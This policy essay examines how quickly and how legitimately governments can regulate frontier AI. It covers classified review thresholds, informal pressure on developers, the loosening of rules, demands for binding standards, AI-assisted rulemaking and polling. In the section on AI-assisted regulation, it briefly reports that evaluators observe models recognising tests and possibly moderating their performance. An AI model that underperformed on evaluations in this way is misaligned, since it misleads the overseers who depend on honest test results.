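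But a veto depends on somebody paying attention, because a delegated act takes effect if neither institution objects. A veto also can't make an official act. The US Congress usually lacks even this option. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it has had to pass a law to cancel an agency's action, and the president can veto that law.

The bigger difficulty is a situation that the legislature did not foresee. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The members who voted for it can hardly have considered whether Commerce should be able to take a chatbot away from its American users because foreigners also used it, so their vote is little evidence that they consented to this use of the power. A new AI statute will have the same problem within a few years if capabilities keep changing at close to the current rate. Legislators could partly allow for this by listing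 the dangers they had in mind and letting orders about those dangers run for their full term. An order about any other danger would lapse after, say, 14 days unless the legislature voted to continue it. Officials and companies would argue about which dangers the list covered, but they would rightly be arguing about what the legislature had foreseen.

The argument also leaves out the decisions that others make while a legislature debates. If a company releases a model's weights in the eighth month of a two-year debate, the legislature can no longer decide whether to allow the release. Senator Bernie Sanders told a forum in Washington that the public had had "virtually no input" into AI and that a handful of very rich people had made nearly all the decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

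In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that waiting can also leave the public with less control over the government. He prefers an imperfect statute soon to a better one later, because officials are already extending their influence over AI developers without a statute, and because Congress has often given the executive more power when acting late and in response to events, as it did with the PATRIOT Act.

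Still, an official who acts quickly doesn't give the public a say either. The decision passes from a company's executives to someone voters can remove, at least indirectly, which by Sanders's account is an improvement. But a government order carries penalties, whereas a company selling a product doesn't force anyone to buy it. Coercion needs a justification that the people subject to it can examine. So the risk of delay can justify acting before a full debate, but not withholding the reasons afterwards. The deliberation argument is most persuasive against old powers that officials adapt to new purposes, and much less persuasive against a standby rule whose duties legislators have debated in full.

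### When the criteria are classified

The public can't read the threshold that triggers a review under the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI. The director of the National Security Agency sets it using classified tests, and under the order's text officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The administration finished the accompanying framework for voluntary reviews by the start of August. It then told a handful of technology companies that it wouldn't publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. They withheld all 30 records they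 had found (60 pages), including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The request also covered records identifying the framework's legal authority.

This arrangement does poorly on nearly every element in the table. Congress did not vote on it, and the order creates no right enforceable in court. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. The arrangement also treats developers unequally, because small developers can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review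 framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

Some secrecy has a reasonable defence. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* accepts that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But it argues that the reviews are mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what new models can do in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the test tasks would also let developers train their models to pass them.

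That defence is stronger for the tests than for the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but asks whether it will be a governance process with published thresholds, time limits and accountability, or only a way for officials to keep their discretion. She notes that for decades, published export rules have specified the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that bring a product under control, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing which automated cyber capabilities lead to a review.

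The comparison with encryption isn't exact. Any engineer can count the bits in a key, but a developer who reads that the threshold is "able to break into a defended company network unaided" may not know whether its model qualifies until somebody runs the secret test. The law could let an independent reviewer with a security clearance repeat the test when a developer disputes the result. That would add a week or two, but only to disputed cases.

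This secrecy didn't save any time, because the agencies had 60 days to write the framework and could have published a threshold the day they finished. It may well slow the government down, since Semafor reports industry concern that companies may not volunteer their models without a briefing from officials.

### Agreements under threat

A voluntary framework matters less if companies can ignore it, but Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute doubts that they can. When Emil Michael of the White House task force hinted at further export controls on uncooperative companies, Londoño wrote that this "could be interpreted as another instance of jawboning". Jawboning is informal pressure in which officials get what they want by hinting at sanctions, without issuing an order.

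In June, for example, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It restricted Anthropic's models the same month. Leicht thinks developers go along partly because they fear what officials would otherwise do, and partly because their own products alarm them. He adds that once the government has 30 days to look at a model, officials can delay its release just by running the evaluations slowly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) similarly asked whether the government might use the early-access period to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions.

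An informal request is the fastest tool. It needs no statute, finding or signature, and a company can comply the same day. But its agreement means little if it was afraid to refuse, and its customers and competitors aren't consulted. Londoño's main complaint is that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies have kept their commitments, and no threshold defines a breach. He fears that a future administration could use the same threats against a company whose model it considered "too woke" or a source of misinformation. He goes too far in suggesting that a company can't get a court to review such conduct, since Anthropic won much of its Californian case against the Pentagon in August. However, a company that gives in to an informal request has no order to challenge in court.

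Government pressure on companies isn't always improper. Regulators commonly settle cases with companies that would rather not be sued, which saves both sides time. A fair test seems to be whether the government could lawfully order what it is requesting, for the reason it gives. If Commerce could suspend a model for 30 days because of a cyber risk, then asking for a ten-day delay on the same evidence passes the test and is easier for both sides. Officials fail it when they threaten an export ban to get a company to change its model's political answers, because they could not order that change. Outsiders can apply this test only if they know about the request. A statute could, without slowing officials down, require them to record every request to delay or withdraw a model and publish it within, say, 30 days, with technical details removed.

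### Using fast powers to loosen rules

Governments can also use fast powers to remove duties. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed another order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, that revoked further AI policies described as barriers to innovation. About 16 months later, the administration changed course and asked developers for early access to their models. Mondaq (2026) attributes the change to models such as Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. At four months per doubling, the task horizon would have doubled about four times between the two decisions.

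The revocation was not obviously less legitimate than the order it ended. Congress had not voted on either, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. When a president makes a rule by signature, the next president can end it the same way. This is a risk for people who support fast powers because they expect cautious officials to hold them.

Delegated thresholds raise the same issue. By Epoch AI's estimates, raising the EU's threshold tenfold in mid-2025 would have exempted most of the models above it. If too little deliberation is an objection to tightening a rule, it should also be an objection to loosening one. In practice, the procedures protect companies better than the public. A developer that becomes subject to a duty knows at once and can usually sue, while the people who lose protection when a duty is removed are scattered and often have no right to sue.

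Pro-market critics would answer that imposing a rule differs in principle from lifting one, because a rule restrains people who have done nothing wrong and lifting it restores their freedom. That argument is convincing when the developer and its customers bear the risk. It is much less convincing for a model that might help somebody attack a hospital, because the patients never agreed to bear that risk.

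A threshold that is too low costs companies money until somebody raises it, but one that is too high might let a developer irreversibly release the weights of a dangerous model. This favours making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does the opposite by letting Commerce raise the threshold for covered models but not lower it. Banning loosening entirely would also be a mistake, because outdated thresholds burden developers of weaker models for no benefit and legislators would be more reluctant to delegate a power that could only tighten rules. A better rule would require officials to publish reasons and take public comment before raising the threshold, but let them lower it immediately in an emergency and take comments afterwards.

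### The demand for binding government standards

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Common Cause to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies. They ask Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states may exceed. They think voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies choose to disclose.

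The signatories mainly worry about who makes the rules, while Londoño worries about what limits the rule-maker. A single statute could meet much of both demands by setting binding duties and stating the criteria, the required reasons and the route of appeal. The two camps already agree to some extent in opposing secrecy. Stan reports that a coalition from left and right wants the White House framework published, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, told Semafor that it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The camps would still disagree about how many duties the statute should contain and whether states could add more.

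The letter doesn't address how quickly the standards should change once they exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes this up in a separate blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), because it expects automated AI research to be the capability most likely to advance too quickly for any fixed cycle of reviewing standards. Under its proposal, developers would report confidentially to the federal government on that automation every quarter, and within four business days after a material change. These reports would speed up detection without giving officials any new power to act, so they raise few legitimacy problems. But because the reports would be confidential, the public would have to trust officials to respond to them.

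### Letting AI systems take some of the decisions

Caputo considers a more radical way to keep up, letting AI systems do part of the regulating. He compares them to government agencies. A legislature creates an agency to know more than it does, and then has to control a body whose reasoning it can't fully check and whose aims may drift from its own. Administrative law deals with this by limiting what the legislature may hand over, requiring agencies to give their true reasons, and making them listen to the public.

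He would apply similar limits to AI. Given clear guidance about the purpose, a system could research where to set the threshold at which a company must fully evaluate a model, though an accountable human might still have to accept or reject the proposed number. Humans might need to decide or closely supervise some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and autonomous weapons. AI would save time in analysis and drafting. A system that could sort thousands of public comments in an afternoon might shorten the six to 12 months that a delegated act needs before adoption, but not the objection period that follows.

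Caputo acknowledges the main objection, that humans may be unable to understand an AI system's decision or tell whether it serves their interests. Requiring the system to give reasons helps only if those reasons actually produced the decision. He hopes that research into models' internal workings could eventually guarantee this better than we can for human officials. That may happen, but evaluators already report models that recognise tests and may moderate their performance, so a regulator shouldn't rely on such a guarantee yet.

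Letting AI choose the thresholds raises two further accountability problems. The most capable systems come from the companies that the thresholds would govern, so a regulator might be asking Claude how strictly to regulate Anthropic. Human approval can also become a formality, because an official who approves 50 recommendations a day, each with 200 pages of analysis, isn't really deciding anything. Voters who dislike a decision can't remove the AI system that made it. Using AI to summarise evidence and test draft rules carries much less of this risk than letting it choose the threshold, and would probably still save most of the time.

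### What the public supports

Surveys give some indication of what people would consent to, though popularity doesn't make a rule legitimate. The most useful is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which gives its wording and methods. Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Eighty per cent supported a federal power to block the release of an AI system "if it is found to pose a ...".

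The wording makes that easy to support because it presents the risk as real without saying who found it or how serious it is. The published results for another question in the same set also include no "not sure" option. In a Verasight poll that let people say they were unsure, 49% said the government should have the final say if it and AI companies disagree over safety, 16% said the companies should, and 35% were not sure. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

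Other polls had broadly similar results. In a survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute interviewed them on 10 and 11 June, just before the government used an off switch.

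People can support a power without trusting those who hold it. In an October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If that figure and Verasight's 80% had held at the same time, at least 47% of adults would have wanted to give a blocking power to a government whose handling of AI they disapproved of. The polls were months apart, so this is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to write limits into the power. None of the survey reports mentions a question about giving up public consultation, or accepting secret criteria, in return for a faster response. In Verasight's closest question, which was about openness, 89% supported making companies publish the safety-test results for their most powerful systems.
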